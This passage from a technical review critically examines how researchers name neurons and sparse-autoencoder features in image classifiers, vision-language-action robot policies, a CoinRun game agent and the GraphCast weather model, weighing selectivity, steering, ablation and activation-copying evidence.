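Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, argue that some neurons shouldn't get names at all. Earlier research found that networks contain redundant neurons that contribute nothing to decisions, and naming one of these suggests a reason for the decision that played no part in it. Their method, SIEVE, tries to remove such neurons first. It computes

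$$r = \frac{\text{99th percentile of the neuron's activations}}{\text{median of the neuron's activations}}$$

over the probe dataset and keeps the neuron only if $r$ is above 10. For the neurons that remain, it crops the 20 strongest images to their active regions, groups similar crops and uses CLIP to pick two names for each group from a word list.

SIEVE then generates pictures from each name and measures the *activation rate*, the share of pictures that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the probe photographs do. The images that most strongly activated neuron 162 in a ResNet-18 suggested both "Small Round Beards" and "Curly Dense Coat". The activation rate was 26% for beards and 98% for coats, so SIEVE rejected the name "Small Round Beards".

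SIEVE's names had an average activation rate of 86% across ResNet-50 neurons, compared with 58% for the best rival, CLIP-Dissect. Much of that lead comes from discarding names with below-average rates before computing the final average. Without this step, SIEVE's rate was 73%.

The filter doesn't measure whether a neuron affects decisions. It measures selectivity, which is a different property. The neurons SIEVE examines feed directly into the output layer, where the score for class $k$ in a network like ResNet-50 is

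$$s_k = b_k + \sum_i w_{ki}\, a_i$$

with $a_i$ the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ki}$ its weight for the class. A neuron with a median of 2 and a 99th percentile of 12 has a ratio of 6, so SIEVE would drop it, even if large weights let it decide between two breeds of dog. A neuron with a ratio of 50 would pass even if all its weights were close to zero. The ratio is also no use for most SAE features, because a feature that is inactive on more than half of the images has a median of zero.

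The CCMAS result from Morcos and colleagues gave reason to doubt that a neuron's selectivity is a good guide to its function, and *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) adds another case. It identifies neurons in an image-reconstruction model that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy noise found in radar images. "Speckle" may describe when these neurons activate, but restoring 36 of them alone did not improve the reconstructions.

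Ji and colleagues did ablate some neurons. When they ablated neuron 39 in ResNet-50, which responds mainly to cats' eyes, accuracy fell mostly for cats and related animals. That is much better evidence than a high ratio that the neuron plays a role in the decision.

### When the test is at fault

A generated picture may lack what the unit responds to. Kopf and colleagues note that a generator may never have learned some concepts and may struggle with abstract ones such as "white objects". When Ji and colleagues tried SIEVE on a classifier of satellite images, the generated pictures differed clearly from the real ones in viewpoint and texture. The activation rate for SIEVE's names was 84% on a classifier of ordinary scenes but 75% on the satellite classifier, and the rate for CLIP-Dissect's names fell from 57% to 43%. Better generators help. When Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA the generator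 DALL-E 3 instead of Stable Diffusion 1.5, its descriptions of ResNet-152 units became better at predicting which pictures would activate them strongly.

A generator can also make a wrong name look right. If the prompt is "sled dog", the generator will probably draw snow too, because most sled dogs in its training data stood on snow. A unit that responds to snow would then pass CoSy under the name "sled dog". If CLIP proposes the names, it may make the same association, because it also learned from captioned pictures on the web. Stable Diffusion XL also uses CLIP text encoders to encode its prompts. So when a method names units with CLIP and checks the names with Stable Diffusion, as SIEVE does, the check is less independent of the naming than it looks. Prompting explicitly for a sled dog on grass reduces the problem.

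Steering may put the network into a state that never normally occurs. In a real photograph, a feature is usually active at only some positions, alongside other features. Ferrando and colleagues added the feature at every position of a blank picture, with a strength they had tuned on 500 features. Their tests with random directions show that the answer depends on which direction they add, but not that the language model uses the feature the same way when it processes a real photograph of a branch.

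Because of these problems, a name can fail CoSy and still be right. The generator may have drawn the wrong thing, or the object may be so small that averaging the channel's map hides the response. A researcher should look at the pictures before rejecting the name, and repeat the test with real photographs if there are any. If the pictures do show the named thing and the unit is inactive on most of them, the name is at least too broad. A narrower name could still be right, such as "lit lamp with a fabric shade" instead of "lamp".

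A failed intervention doesn't disprove a claim about what activates a feature. If steering a "branch" feature makes the language model describe fog, the feature doesn't promote branches at that strength, but it may still activate for them. If ablating the feature changes nothing, this shows only that the network can produce the same output without it on those images.

A name that passes MAIA's tests may still be wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that a problem may exist even when MAIA finds no evidence of one. MAIA tries only a small number of pictures per unit and may never generate one that shows an exception to the name.

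## Robot features named for grasping and carrying

A grasp takes time, so researchers name a robot feature by comparing its activation over time with a recording of what the robot did. Swann and colleagues did this for two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and OpenVLA. π0.5 has a backbone, PaliGemma, that processes the camera images and the instruction, and a smaller network, the action expert, that produces the movements. OpenVLA uses a single language model for both.

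Swann and colleagues ran the models on recorded attempts at tasks, called *episodes*. LIBERO, a simulated collection, supplied 1,693 episodes of 40 tabletop tasks in about 20 scenes. DROID, recorded on real robots in many places, supplied 2,000 episodes with 1,545 different instructions. At each moment, the π0.5 backbone has a separate list of activations for each of 768 image patches and for each piece of text. They averaged these into one list per moment before training their SAEs, partly to save storage.

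### Matching bursts to the video

To find features worth naming, the researchers picked a random episode and lined up each feature's activation with the camera frames. A short, strong burst during a recognisable event, such as the gripper closing, suggested a name. They then checked whether the bursts occurred during the same kind of event in ten varied episodes where the feature was most active.

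Feature F1129, from layer 5 of the π0.5 backbone on LIBERO, activates both when the robot picks an object up and when it puts it down. It therefore has two bursts when the robot moves one object and four when it moves two. "Grasp" would be too narrow a name, so the researchers named it "grasp/place".

Other names depend on the chosen activation threshold. F586, a DROID feature named "pinch grasp", activates when the gripper closes on something thin, such as the edge of a plate or a towel. It also activates for cans and blocks, about half as strongly. With a low threshold, it would look like a general grasp feature. It may actually track how far the gripper is open.

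Swann and colleagues drew 20 features at random from each of six layers and judged 95 of the 120 interpretable. They judged the features by eye and set no minimum for precision or recall.

### Easy to interpret but tied to one scene

DROID feature F322 activates most strongly when a robot grasps chess pieces in one office, and more weakly for chess boards elsewhere. It doesn't respond to grasps in general, so the name "grasp" would be much too broad, though someone who saw only its strongest activations could reasonably choose it.

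Swann and colleagues call a feature *memorised* if it is tied to particular episodes, a particular scene or a narrow variant of a task, and *general* if it recurs across episodes, scenes and task variants. They use four measures to distinguish the two.

| Measure | Meaning | Typical of a general feature |
|---|---|---|
| Episode coverage, $c$ | Share of episodes in which the feature activates | High |
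| Onset count, $o$ | Average number of times it switches on in those episodes | Well above 1 |
| Mean activation, $a$ | Average strength while it is active | Higher |
| Relative run length, $r$ | How long it stays on, as a share of the episode | Short |

For each dataset, they labelled 15 general and 15 memorised features by hand and fitted a classifier to the labels. The LIBERO version is

$$P(\text{general}) = \sigma(-4.20 + 1.89\,o + 1.80\,c + 0.52\,a - 0.36\,r), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

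A feature counts as general if the result is above 0.5. The classifiers put nearly all features in the memorised group, including in layers where most of the sampled features were easy to interpret.

| Policy and data | Layer | Sampled features judged interpretable | Features classed as memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | Backbone 5 | 18 of 20 | 2,012 of 2,044 (98.4%) |
| π0.5, DROID | Backbone 5 | 17 of 20 | 1,942 of 2,046 (94.9%) |
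| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 8 | 16 of 20 | 1,767 of 1,775 (99.5%) |

Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets than on the percentages themselves, and conclude that more varied training data produces more general features. That is plausible, but the two datasets have different classifiers, which may account for some of the gap.

When the researchers held out one labelled feature at a time, the LIBERO classifier got all 30 right and the DROID classifier got 29. These scores are weak evidence of accuracy on thousands of less clear-cut features, because the researchers had left out every feature they found ambiguous and had used some of the classifiers' measures when choosing the labels.

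The researchers point out some mistakes themselves. LIBERO feature F1939 activates near the start of 73% of episodes, whatever the scene or task, and probably reflects the arm's starting position. It switches on exactly once per episode, with a mean activation of 0.037 and a run length of 0.127. The formula gives σ(−4.20 + 1.89 + 1.32 + 0.02 − 0.05) = σ(−1.02), or about 0.27, so the feature is classified as memorised. Even if it had activated in every episode, the score would have been only 0.37. The LIBERO classifier therefore misclassifies general features that activate once per episode, unless their activation is much stronger than this one's.

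DROID feature F1381 has the same problem. Swann and colleagues say it activates when a robot grasps a lid, whether the lid is metal, glass, paper or plastic. It activates in 116 of the 135 episodes whose instructions contain the word "lid", a recall of 86%, and in 336 others, with instructions such as opening a pot. Lids are rare in DROID, so the feature's coverage is low and the classifier labels it memorised.

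"Lid grasp" may not be the right name either, because F1381 stays on for about 99% of an episode, far longer than a grasp takes. "Lid in view" or "task involving a lid" fits that timing better. A researcher could choose between them by leaving a lid on the table during an unrelated task and checking whether F1381 turns on.

### Is the share of general features really so low?

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* argues that the low share of general features results from how Swann and colleagues built their SAEs and chose names. Its method, MIND, trains the SAE on each image patch, word and action position separately. MIND takes names from a fixed list that has separate entries for "grasped", "lifted" and "carried". It keeps a name only if it also holds on new episodes, where the feature must have a precision of at least 0.9 and a recall of at least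 0.05, and must activate in at least five episodes.

In four LIBERO tasks, π0.5's features kept 42 to 53 different names per task, compared with 13 to 16 for individual neurons and other raw positions in the same layers. On OpenVLA, names also held on a task that the researchers had excluded from both training and naming. An SAE trained on an untrained copy of the policy produced no names.

This is good evidence that robot policies contain general features, and scoring names on new episodes is clearly better than checking them by eye. However, MIND counts names, not the share of features that are general, so its results could be compatible with a figure like 98%. The recall requirement is also so low that a feature could keep the name "grasped" while staying inactive in 95% of the moments when the robot is grasping something.

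*Beyond Task Success*, by other researchers, reuses the original approach's four measures, adds three more and fits a new classifier to compare several kinds of robot model.

### "Transport" or "near the goal"?

F1902, another LIBERO feature from backbone layer 5, activates between the bursts of F1129, after the robot has picked up an object and before it puts it down. Swann and colleagues named it "transport". Its activation also grows roughly linearly as the arm approaches the goal, and they suggest that it also reflects closeness to the goal. The label "transport" explains the timing but not the growth, because the robot is carrying the object for the whole trip.

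Another reason to doubt the label "carrying" is that F1902 activates in more than 99% of the 1,693 LIBERO episodes, so at most 16 lack it. One LIBERO-Goal task is to turn on a stove, which involves no carrying. Tasks in that group have about 43 episodes each, so F1902 very probably activated in most of the stove episodes, though perhaps only weakly.

The researchers also steered F1902 in three simulated tasks, adding its direction to the layer from the tenth time step onwards. The tasks were moving a bowl from a drawer to a plate, putting a mug on a plate, and putting a can of soup in a basket. Each time, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal. In the soup task, the arm hit the basket and pushed it out of the way.

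This shows that the feature can affect the robot's behaviour, but not which name is right. The arm would head for the goal if F1902 signals that the object is in the gripper, because that is the next step after a grasp, but also if F1902 simply promotes movement towards the goal. "Near the goal" arguably fits worst, since a robot that has arrived should lower or release the object rather than keep travelling. The gripper's movements might help distinguish the first two readings, because a policy behaving as if it held an object would probably keep the gripper closed on the way and open it on arrival.

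A fourth possibility is that F1902 responds to a region of space. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that SAEs can split a continuous quantity, such as arm position, into several features that each cover one region. Many LIBERO tasks share a scene, so a feature for one part of the table could easily look like a feature for the goal. When researchers replay a whole set of activations from one task in another, it is similarly unclear whether the activations represent the task or the place.

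Three situations would separate the rival names for what activates F1902:

| Situation | "Carrying" | "Near the goal" | "Carrying near the goal" | "Arm in this part of the table" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object in the gripper, far from the goal | Active | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |
| Empty gripper at the usual goal | Inactive | Active | Inactive | Active |
| Object in the gripper, at a goal moved across the table | Active | Active | Active | Inactive |

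Each name predicts a different column, and all three situations are easy to set up in a simulator. Ordinary recordings already contain a brief version of the second situation, because the gripper is empty but still at the goal just after it releases an object. If F1902 drops to zero at that moment, "near the goal" is too broad. For now, "carrying near the goal" fits the timing and the growth best, but it doesn't explain the stove episodes.

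### Hovering above the object

The evidence for F128's label, "pre-grasp alignment", is stronger. The feature activates when the gripper is above the target object before a grasp, and its activation rises as the object moves towards the centre of the wrist camera's image. When Swann and colleagues steered it on three tasks, the robot approached the right object and then hovered above it without picking it up.

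Few other labels would explain the hovering. If the feature meant "object in the gripper", the arm should have moved away from the object, and if it meant "close the gripper", the arm should have attempted a grasp, perhaps too early. General disruption is also an unlikely explanation, because the arm still found the right object.

Still, "pre-grasp" may be slightly too narrow. F128 activates again after the robot has put the object down, if the arm returns to directly above it, so "aligned above an object" would cover more of its activity. It's also unclear why the robot hovers. The researchers kept adding the feature until the end of the episode, which may have stopped the policy from moving on to the grasp. If they turned off the steering while the robot hovered and it then picked up the object, that would support this explanation.

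F128 is not typical. Swann and colleagues warn that many features with clean activation patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when steered. They tested steering only in simulation and list the lack of tests on a physical robot as a limitation.

MIND reports a feature in π0.5 whose effect was the opposite of its name. The feature reliably activated when the policy was about to move the arm in a particular direction, but fixing it at a high value cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% for random features. In OpenVLA, by contrast, 12 of 14 motion features moved the arm the way their names describe. The π0.5 name may well describe accurately when the feature activates, but an engineer who used the feature to control the arm would send it the wrong way.

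MIND also named features on a physical robot arm running π0.5, though its steering experiments were in simulation. In one task, the robot had to put a lid on a pot. Some features named for holding the lid activated briefly in attempts where the robot never grasped it, which led the system to misreport why those attempts had failed.

### Reading names off the vocabulary

A robot policy outputs movements, but its backbone usually started out as a model that could produce text. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used that leftover vocabulary to name neurons without any recordings of the robot. Part of each layer computes

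$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, w_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the layer's output. Comparing $w_i$ with the vocabulary shows which words the neuron would promote if the model were still writing text. Häon and colleagues counted a neuron as having a pattern if at least 4 of its top 30 words had something in common. That is a loose standard, since the other 26 can be unrelated.

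They then grouped neurons with similar words, such as words for speed, and fixed all the activations in a group at a chosen value. In simulated tasks with OpenVLA, fixing the "fast" groups produced arm movements about 28% larger on average than fixing the "slow" groups.

Tests with a physical arm gave mixed results. Steering with a "low" group made the robot carry a toy penguin lower than usual, but steering with a "high" group made little difference. A "slow" group reduced the size of the predicted movements, while a "fast" group left them close to normal. Häon and colleagues suggest that the policy's normal movements may already count as high and fast. In the speed test, the researchers compared the movements each version of the policy predicted, but the robot executed only the unsteered ones, so steering never slowed the arm itself.

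Häon and colleagues note that a group labeled "slow" could mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", which affect speed in the same way but differ greatly in whether the robot finishes its task. Measuring the success rate along with the speed would help separate the two. They also found that a vector associated with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tried the same method with colour words. They told a physical robot to approach some chips, then amplified six "red" or six "yellow" vectors in π0.5. Over ten attempts per condition, neither set consistently moved the arm towards the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. This shows that a clear set of words doesn't guarantee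 a matching effect, though it doesn't refute the findings about speed.

### Starting from events

Jin and colleagues also find features with their own method, which starts from the robot's movements instead of the activations. A program reduces the arm's path to the fewest points that reproduce it closely when joined by straight lines. Each episode has about four to seven points, which tend to fall at moments such as a grasp or a release. The program then groups these points by camera image, arm position, gripper state and progress through the task, and keeps groups that appear in at least half of a task's episodes.

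Each feature gets a score for how well its activation around these events matches a brief pulse, a step up or a step down. This avoids choosing features by how interesting they look in a video. But it can miss events that don't change the arm's path, such as an object slipping from the gripper.

The researchers ablated the features one at a time while the robot worked in simulation, to see whether the policy relies on them. The table gives the average success rate for the features that ranked highest under two scores, and for random ones.

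| Part of the policy | No ablation | Best match to events | Highest average activation | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | 96.8% | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.3% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |

In OpenVLA, matching features to events clearly helped find features that matter. In π0.5's action expert, ablating almost any highly ranked feature made the robot fail, so these failures don't link a feature to a particular event. Even in OpenVLA, ablating features chosen for one task lowered success on a different task by nearly as much.

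A lower success rate after ablation can't confirm a name like "grasp", because a robot can fail in many ways. A better test would check whether ablating the feature spoils the grasp but leaves the approach intact. Jin and colleagues use an AI model to label the groups of events, but they say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

Measuring a robot's movement can reveal effects that success rates miss. When Jin and colleagues multiplied one action-expert feature by 1.5, the robot lifted a bowl 7.2 cm higher than usual and still succeeded in all 20 attempts. A randomly chosen feature raised the lift by 6.1 cm on another task, with 30 successes out of 30. "Lift height" might be a fair name for what either feature does, but finding such a feature clearly didn't require a good match to events.

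The backbone result is also relevant to F128 and F1902, which come from layer 5 of the same π0.5 backbone. Jin and colleagues trained different SAEs, so they didn't test these two features, but ablating any single feature they tested in the backbone barely affected the policy. F128 may therefore be able to make a robot hover without being needed for an ordinary grasp. Ablating F128 during normal attempts and recording how well the gripper lines up with the object would test this.

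## Does a robot's internal state stand for a task or for a place?

Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup from recordings in which the cup always stands in the same spot. A unit that activates on the way there could be named "pick up the cup" or "go to this spot", and both names would have the same precision and recall. Steering can't show which name is right while the cup stays there, because steering the robot towards the cup also steers it towards the spot. The robot feature named "transport" may have this problem.

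To tell the names apart, a researcher has to move the cup. It also helps to copy activations from an old recording into the policy after the cup has moved, because there is a third possible name, "go to where the cup is now". If the policy relies on the unit to choose its target, the names predict the following:

| Name | Cup moved, normal run | Cup moved, old activations copied in |
|---|---|---|
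| "Pick up the cup" | Arm goes to the cup | Arm goes to the cup |
| "Go to this spot" | Arm goes to the old spot | Arm goes to the old spot |
| "Go to where the cup is now" | Arm goes to the cup | Arm goes to the old spot |

Copying alone can't distinguish the last two names, since a recorded position is out of date once the cup has moved.

### Moving the object

In simulation, many robot policies on normal runs go to where an object was in training, even after it has moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) compares six policies on five LIBERO tasks in which the requested object has swapped places with another. Five policies closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been in training, which now held a different object. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

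It is less clear what determines which old spot the arm reaches for. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* reports that in the π family of policies, a new instruction sends the arm to where the newly requested object stood in training. *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) gives a similar account of π0, an earlier member of the family, in which "cream cheese" in an instruction works as "whatever is where the cream cheese used to be". But in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), when the instruction named a different fruit, the arm still reached for the original one in all ten episodes. When the fruits swapped places instead, the policy grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 episodes.

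Although these results are about behaviour rather than features, they are a good reason to distrust the name "cream cheese" for a feature when that name is based on ordinary recordings of such a policy, because the policy may treat the cream cheese as a location.

### Copying activations between tasks

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during task A, then wrote them over its activations while it attempted task B. In π0.5, they overwrote the activations in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. If those activations stand for A's object, the arm should go to that object wherever it is in B's scene, but if they stand for a place, the arm should go to where the object was in the recording.

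To score the result, they compared the direction of the robot's movements $u$ with those recorded for task A, $u_A$, and with a normal run of task B, $u_B$:

$$\Delta = \cos(u, u_A) - \cos(u, u_B)$$

The robot counts as following A if $\Delta$ is above 0.05 and as following B if $\Delta$ is below −0.05. The main results leave out the near-ties in between.

| Policy | Episodes | Followed A, near-ties excluded | Followed A, near-ties counted |
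|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% (different measure) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 52.1% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements, and the last three are other vision-language-action models. In the last column, any positive $\Delta$ counts as following A.

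Excluding near-ties makes no difference for π0.5, where they are 0.3% of comparisons, but it lowers X-VLA's figure from 99.8% to 39.5%. That drop is possible only if about 60% of X-VLA's comparisons were near-ties, so in most of them the robot's movements resembled both tasks about equally. X-VLA's figure is 52.8% if the comparison uses the velocity of the robot's hand instead of the commanded movements.

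GR00T's 6.7% also comes from hand velocity, on 180 episodes. Near-ties made up only 5.6% of the total, too few to explain that low figure. GR00T's commands resembled task A more often than not, but its hand rarely moved as it had in task A. Its results by the first measure ranged from 33.3% to 85.6% across groups of tasks.

SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two results. Copying activations into its action expert made the robot follow A in 78.6% of episodes, while copying them into its vision-language part did so in only 25.6% and tended to make the robot stall.

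Even for π0.5, "followed A" means only that the movements were more like A's than B's. In a smaller test of 35 episodes, the movements had an average cosine of 0.55 with A's recording, whereas normal runs of B averaged 0.90 with another normal run of B. Grant and colleagues also compared the shape of the whole path, allowing for differences in timing. By that measure, 87.0% of 338 episodes were closer to A, but only 45.8% of the 24 long-task episodes were. They attribute the low figure to episodes that the injection cut short.

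The controls show that the content of the copied activations matters. In one set of 54 episodes without injection, π0.5 followed task A once. When the researchers injected a random direction of the same size, 22% of 50 episodes resembled A, 42% resembled B and 36% were near-ties. A random direction therefore disrupts the policy but doesn't make it carry out task A.

Another control, in which the researchers shuffled the recorded steps before copying them in, is harder to interpret. π0.5 still followed A in 87.0% of 54 episodes, compared with 100% in the original order. A steady signal such as "head for this place" should survive shuffling better than a sequence of movements would, but the measure may also be too generous.

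The table also omits the results for ACT, a policy that takes no instructions in words. ACT would have shown whether the effect needs language, but there were only ten pairs of runs, and copying activations at the chosen point left its output bit-for-bit identical. Grant and colleagues accept that ACT therefore provides no evidence about copying between tasks.

### Most of the simulated episodes fit both names

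The 99.6% figure is weaker evidence for telling "object" from "place" than it seems, because 1,614 of the 1,968 episodes come from LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share one scene. If task A is about a bowl and task B is about a wine bottle, the bowl is still in its usual place during task B. An arm that moves there could be following either the bowl or the place.

The other 354 episodes come from groups of tasks with more varied scenes, and the overall rate is too high for their results to have been very different. But the clearest test used a physical robot arm, and the researchers moved the object themselves.

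The researchers trained π0.5 on 335 recorded episodes of seven tabletop tasks. They then copied activations between two of the tasks, putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

| What they wrote into the last two layers | Robot stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Robot moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
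| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| A random direction of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight trials where copying failed, the arm did reach for the toy but couldn't get a grip on it.

The researchers then moved the object by 10 to 15 cm and copied in the old activations. The arm went to the recorded position in 50 of 50 trials, where it closed on empty air or, if another block was there, picked up that block instead. Without copied activations, the same policy reached for the object in its new position.

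Of the three names in the first table, only "go to where the cup is now" predicts both results. On this arm, the last two layers seem to carry a target position that the policy normally computes from the camera images. The simulated version of π0.5 behaves more like "go to this spot", since it usually returned to the old place even on normal runs.

### Why the last two layers are a poor place to look for objects

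Even a result of 50 out of 50 is weak evidence that π0.5 has a feature that stands for an object. π0.5 generates each movement by refining random numbers in ten steps. When Grant and colleagues copied in the last two layers and also reused the random numbers from the recording, the simulated policy's output matched the recorded movement exactly. They reused the random numbers on the physical arm too, so the camera images could no longer affect the movement.

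A policy with an excellent "cup" feature in an earlier layer would also go to the old spot if layers 16 and 17 were overwritten. If layer 5 represents the cup and layer 12 works out where it is, the overwriting discards both results. The experiment shows what the last two layers carry together, and it would be surprising if the final step before a movement did not specify where to move.

The other simulated runs used fresh random numbers, which may be why they resembled task A only loosely. In two checks, fresh random numbers produced errors about twice and nearly four times as large as the movement.

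A weaker version of the intervention mixes the recorded activations with the live ones, so the camera still has some influence. In tests on seven pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, the robot followed A in 4 of 35 episodes when the recording made up a quarter of the mixture, and in 34 when it made up half. At equal strength, then, the recorded signal had more influence on the robot's behavior than the live one. However, these tasks also share a scene, so the result doesn't show whether the signal specifies an object or a place.

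To test whether a feature stands for "cup" or "this spot", a researcher would move the cup, then copy that single feature from a layer early enough that later layers can still combine it with the camera image. If the arm went to the cup's new position, the name "this spot" would be wrong.

### Seventy-nine names and what ablation did to them

Grant and colleagues also named individual features, by contrasting episodes that involve a concept with episodes that don't. They trained more than 520 SAEs on five policies and gave each feature $f$ a score for each concept:

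$$\text{score}_f = d_f \times \text{freq}_f, \qquad d_f = \frac{\text{mean with the concept} - \text{mean without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Here $\text{freq}_f$ reflects how often the feature is active. This produced 79 concept names, including "put", "open", "bowl" and "stove".

A high score doesn't show that a feature represents a concept, because anything else that distinguishes the same episodes would score just as well. For example, the "interact" feature in π0.5 separates "interact" tasks from the others with 100% accuracy, but only one of the ten tasks in that test counts as "interact". A feature that responded to the furniture in that task's scene, or to the part of the table where the arm works, would be just as accurate. "Open" has only two tasks. "Put" has seven, which makes a coincidence less likely, but the score would only isolate putting if those seven tasks differed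 from the other three in no other way.

The researchers also ablated single features for particular concepts in particular tasks and measured how often the robot succeeded. Ablation had no effect in 28% of these concept-task combinations for SmolVLA, 54% for π0.5, 59% for GR00T, 82% for X-VLA and 92% for OpenVLA-OFT.

Grant and colleagues take this as a sign of redundancy, with several features carrying the same concept. But the name may instead be wrong, or at least describe something the policy doesn't use. For example, a feature named "bowl" that responded to one corner of the table might make no difference to a policy that gets the bowl's position from elsewhere. And if the task doesn't involve the concept, a correctly named feature should also have no effect.

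On LIBERO-Object, ablating features chosen by contrasting concepts left π0.5's success rate at 93%. Ablating features chosen by how well they tracked the arm's movements lowered it by 14 percentage points. The movement features may cause the robot's behavior while the concept features merely accompany it, or the model may encode concepts more redundantly than movements.

Ablating all the features with the same name at once would help test that name. If they are redundant copies of "open", the robot should lose its ability to open things but still carry objects normally. If the name is wrong, the robot should either behave as before or fail at something unrelated. How the robot fails would again matter more than how often, especially in π0.5's action expert. In most of its layers, ablating a single feature cut success by at least 50 points in 40% or more of the combinations. Grant and colleagues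 say that some features they identified controlled general movements and had no clear conceptual meaning.

### The goal in the vision-language part

The vision-language part of a policy is a more promising place to look for objects. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler words. They then added one direction, computed from the difference between the true instruction and the filler, to layer 2 of the vision-language part at the instruction's positions.

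| Condition | Episodes in which π0.5 completed the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the task's direction | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus another task's direction | 2 of 150 |

Similar edits failed on OpenVLA-OFT but worked on SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, though not always with a single direction. SAE features can also carry this signal. In layer 5 of π0.5, the robot completed 64 of 150 episodes with a direction built from 32 SAE features, compared with 74 with the layer's original direction.

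So the vision-language part clearly contains something that selects a goal. But the objects were in their usual places, so the result again can't show whether that goal is the bowl or the place where the bowl usually stands. If π0 treats "cream cheese" as a location, a direction computed from those words could well select a location too.

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) moves the arm and the object independently, so their positions are no longer linked. The target's position can then be read from the activations of the action expert, and more accurately from those of the vision-language part. This makes it unlikely that such activations hold only remembered positions. It doesn't show that the policy uses the target's current position, since a policy could hold this information and still send the arm to the old one.

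### CoinRun

The same confound appeared earlier in CoinRun, a simple video game without language. The player runs from left to right, avoiding obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In the standard game the coin is always at the end of the level, so the player's behaviour is consistent with either "get the coin" or "get to the end".

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues named features in a network that had learned to play the video game CoinRun. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to group the channels of one layer into a small number of directions, looked at the image patches that activated each direction most, and wrote labels by hand, such as "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "long left-facing wall". Some labels are tentative, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

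"Coin" is too narrow a name for its unit, which also responds strongly when a small square in the top left corner of the screen is white. The game paints this square to show the player's speed, and white means full speed to the right. The researchers found this response by looking for the strongest activation at each screen position separately.

They also measured how much each unit contributed to the network's estimate of its future reward. Coins usually raised the estimate. But every level ends with a long wall as well as a coin, and the researchers say this makes individual contributions hard to interpret. If the estimate should rise by 2% at the end of a level, the network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

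The evidence for the label "buzzsaw" is better, because the researchers removed that direction from the input to the next layer and counted how the player died. Deaths from buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while deaths from other causes barely changed, which is what we would expect if the label is correct. But when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, buzzsaw deaths rose to 32.20% of levels, so the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

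Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels that always had a coin at the end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. Their estimate of future reward was much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to it.

"Get to the end" could mean heading for the final wall or simply moving right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got there. That rules out the wall as the agent's target, even though the reward estimate was highest just in front of it. The network's two outputs, its actions and its reward estimate, therefore need different names.

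Langosco and colleagues measured which pixels affected the reward estimate and found that the wall mattered at least as much as the coin. They did not name any units. Their result doesn't show that "coin" was the wrong name for the unit in the earlier network, because a unit can respond to coins anywhere in a level while the agent runs to the end regardless. A researcher could check the name by recording the unit in levels where the coin has been moved, and could ablate the unit to test whether the agent relies on it.

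Varying the coin's position during training changes what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing it randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level. This training also makes units easier to name, because even ordinary recordings then include cases where the coin is not at the end of the level.

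## The tropical cyclone feature and other named features in weather models

Researchers can move a cup in a simulator and see where the robot's arm goes, but they mostly test weather models on recorded weather, in which tropical cyclones always come with fast rotation, heavy rain and very moist air. They could easily name a feature "tropical cyclone" when it responds to only one of these.

MacMillan and Ouellette gave the name "tropical cyclone feature" to feature 3243 in GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. They also named features for sea ice, atmospheric rivers and several daily and seasonal patterns. The evidence for these names varies widely.

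### What GraphCast computes

GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding the predictions back in extends the forecast to ten days. GraphCast was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

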